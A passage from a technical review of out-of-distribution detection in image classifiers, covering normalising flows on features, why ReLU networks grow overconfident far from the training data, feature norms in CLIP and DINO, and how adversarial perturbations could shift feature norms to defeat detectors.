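| ImageNet, ResNet50 | Places | 58.9 → 72.5 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | Textures | 87.9 → 92.9 |
| ImageNet, Swin-T | iNaturalist | 89.3 → 92.2 |
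| ImageNet, Swin-T | Places | 79.6 → 77.0 |

The gains were large for the ResNets and mixed for Swin-T, a small transformer. The flow performed best on textures, but with ResNet50, ReAct was still much better on iNaturalist, with an AUROC of 96.4%.

In the CIFAR-10 network, images with longer feature vectors before normalisation tended to have higher densities after it, and the classifier labelled them correctly more often. The norm was therefore correlated with a measure of familiarity based only on direction, even though including the norm in the flow made detection worse.

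Cook and colleagues also trained flows on the features of 80 ImageNet classifiers. How well the flows detected textures did not depend on the classifiers' accuracy, whereas detection with the largest logit did in Vaze and colleagues' tests. The flows detected textures better when the vectors of each class pointed in more similar directions, with a correlation of 0.72.

### Why scaling up an input raises confidence

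Inputs that resemble nothing in the training data can also produce long feature vectors. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number makes a ReLU classifier's confidence in some class approach 100%.

A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the same units are active, so the logits are a matrix times the input plus a constant vector. As an input x grows in a fixed direction, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the logits are:

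z(αx) = α · Vx + a

V and a no longer change, so the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α, and softmax turns them into near certainty.

A network with one hidden unit shows the effect. The unit's value, h = max(0, x − 1), is the only entry in the feature vector, so h is also the feature norm. Class A has a logit of h, and class B always has a logit of 1.

| Input x | Feature norm | Chosen class | Confidence |
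|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | B | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | B | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2 | A | 0.73 |
| 5 | 4 | A | 0.95 |
| 11 | 10 | A | 0.9999 |

The theorem's one condition is that no two rows of V are identical in any region. This example violates it below x = 1, where the unit is off and both rows are zero. Neither logit depends on x there, so the confidence stays at 0.73 however far x falls. Hein and colleagues consider such a violation very unlikely in a trained network whose output is not constant.

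The last layer's weights are fixed, so the gaps between the logits can grow without limit only if the feature vector's length does too. A detector that treats long vectors as familiar would therefore accept these inputs. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance would eventually reject them, because it grows with the square of the length. Mahalanobis++ might not, because it normalises the vector and so discards its length. The vector's direction settles as the input grows, so the distance approaches a fixed value.

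Photographs can't be brightened without limit, because pixel values have a maximum. A picture whose brightest pixel is at half the maximum can only double in brightness. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues note. It covers ResNets but not vision transformers, because attention and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear. So it cannot explain why unfamiliar objects have large feature norms in ImageNet classifiers.

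Changing the softmax temperature does not help, because the gaps still grow without limit. Radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored examples, avoid the problem because every similarity fades to zero far from all the examples, and the class probabilities become nearly equal. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to a ReLU network and proves that this class's probability dominates far from the training data.

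### Norms in CLIP and DINO

In CLIP, the norm partly follows image quality. Liao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, compared the norms of CLIP's image vectors with people's ratings of how good the pictures looked. They describe the correlation as strong, but their figures for the plain norms are weak to moderate. On three collections of rated pictures, the rank correlations were 0.13, 0.35 and 0.50 for the L1 norm, and 0.30, 0.19 and 0.35 for the L2 norm. Norms also differed substantially between pictures of similar quality but different subjects, so a large norm could reflect a picture's subject rather than its quality.

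Liao and colleagues' adjusted score reached correlations of 0.42 to 0.56, but it divides the absolute values of a vector's entries by their standard deviation, which removes the effect of the vector's length. For example, (1, 3) and (2, 6) both become (1, 3) and get the same score, although the second is twice as long. The better results are therefore evidence about the relative sizes of the entries, not about the norm.

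In transformers, a few patch vectors can have unusually large norms. *SinkPruner* (2026) measured the norms of individual patch vectors in DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. Most were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% were above 150. CLIP also had a small group of patch vectors with very large norms, on a different scale. A norm computed from the sum of the patch vectors could depend largely on these few, and a threshold chosen for one model would not work for another.

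*DINOv3* (2025), the successor to DINOv2, removes the outlying patches by adding registers, extra vectors that belong to no part of the image. But it reports another problem in models with 7 billion parameters. A few entries of the feature vector grew steadily during training and became very large for every image. Such entries can hide differences in the norm. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have norms of 5 and 10, but if both gain a third entry of 100, their norms become 100.1 and 100.5. The paper recommends applying the final layer normalisation before using the features. This suppresses the large entries but can also remove the information in the norm.

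### Deliberate changes to the norm

An attacker could lengthen a feature vector by moving each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so tiny changes add up. If a feature weights each number by plus or minus 0.001, shifting every number by 1/255 of its range in the right direction raises the feature by 0.59. A person would be unlikely to notice the change to the image.

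Yu and colleagues concede that adversarial attacks and unrecognisable images can activate the filters on which their norm depends. Kang and colleagues' attack on digit images was designed only to increase the classifier's loss, but it also lengthened the feature vectors, so an attack designed to increase the norm directly could lengthen them further.

An attacker would lengthen an unfamiliar image's feature vector to pass a threshold that accepts long vectors, but shorten it to pass the ordinary Mahalanobis detector on SwinV2-B, where halving the length was enough for every NINCO image. Normalising the vector stops both attacks, but the attacker can still change its direction. *HALO* (2025) found that an attack designed for softmax scores sharply lowered the AUROC of the relative Mahalanobis distance.
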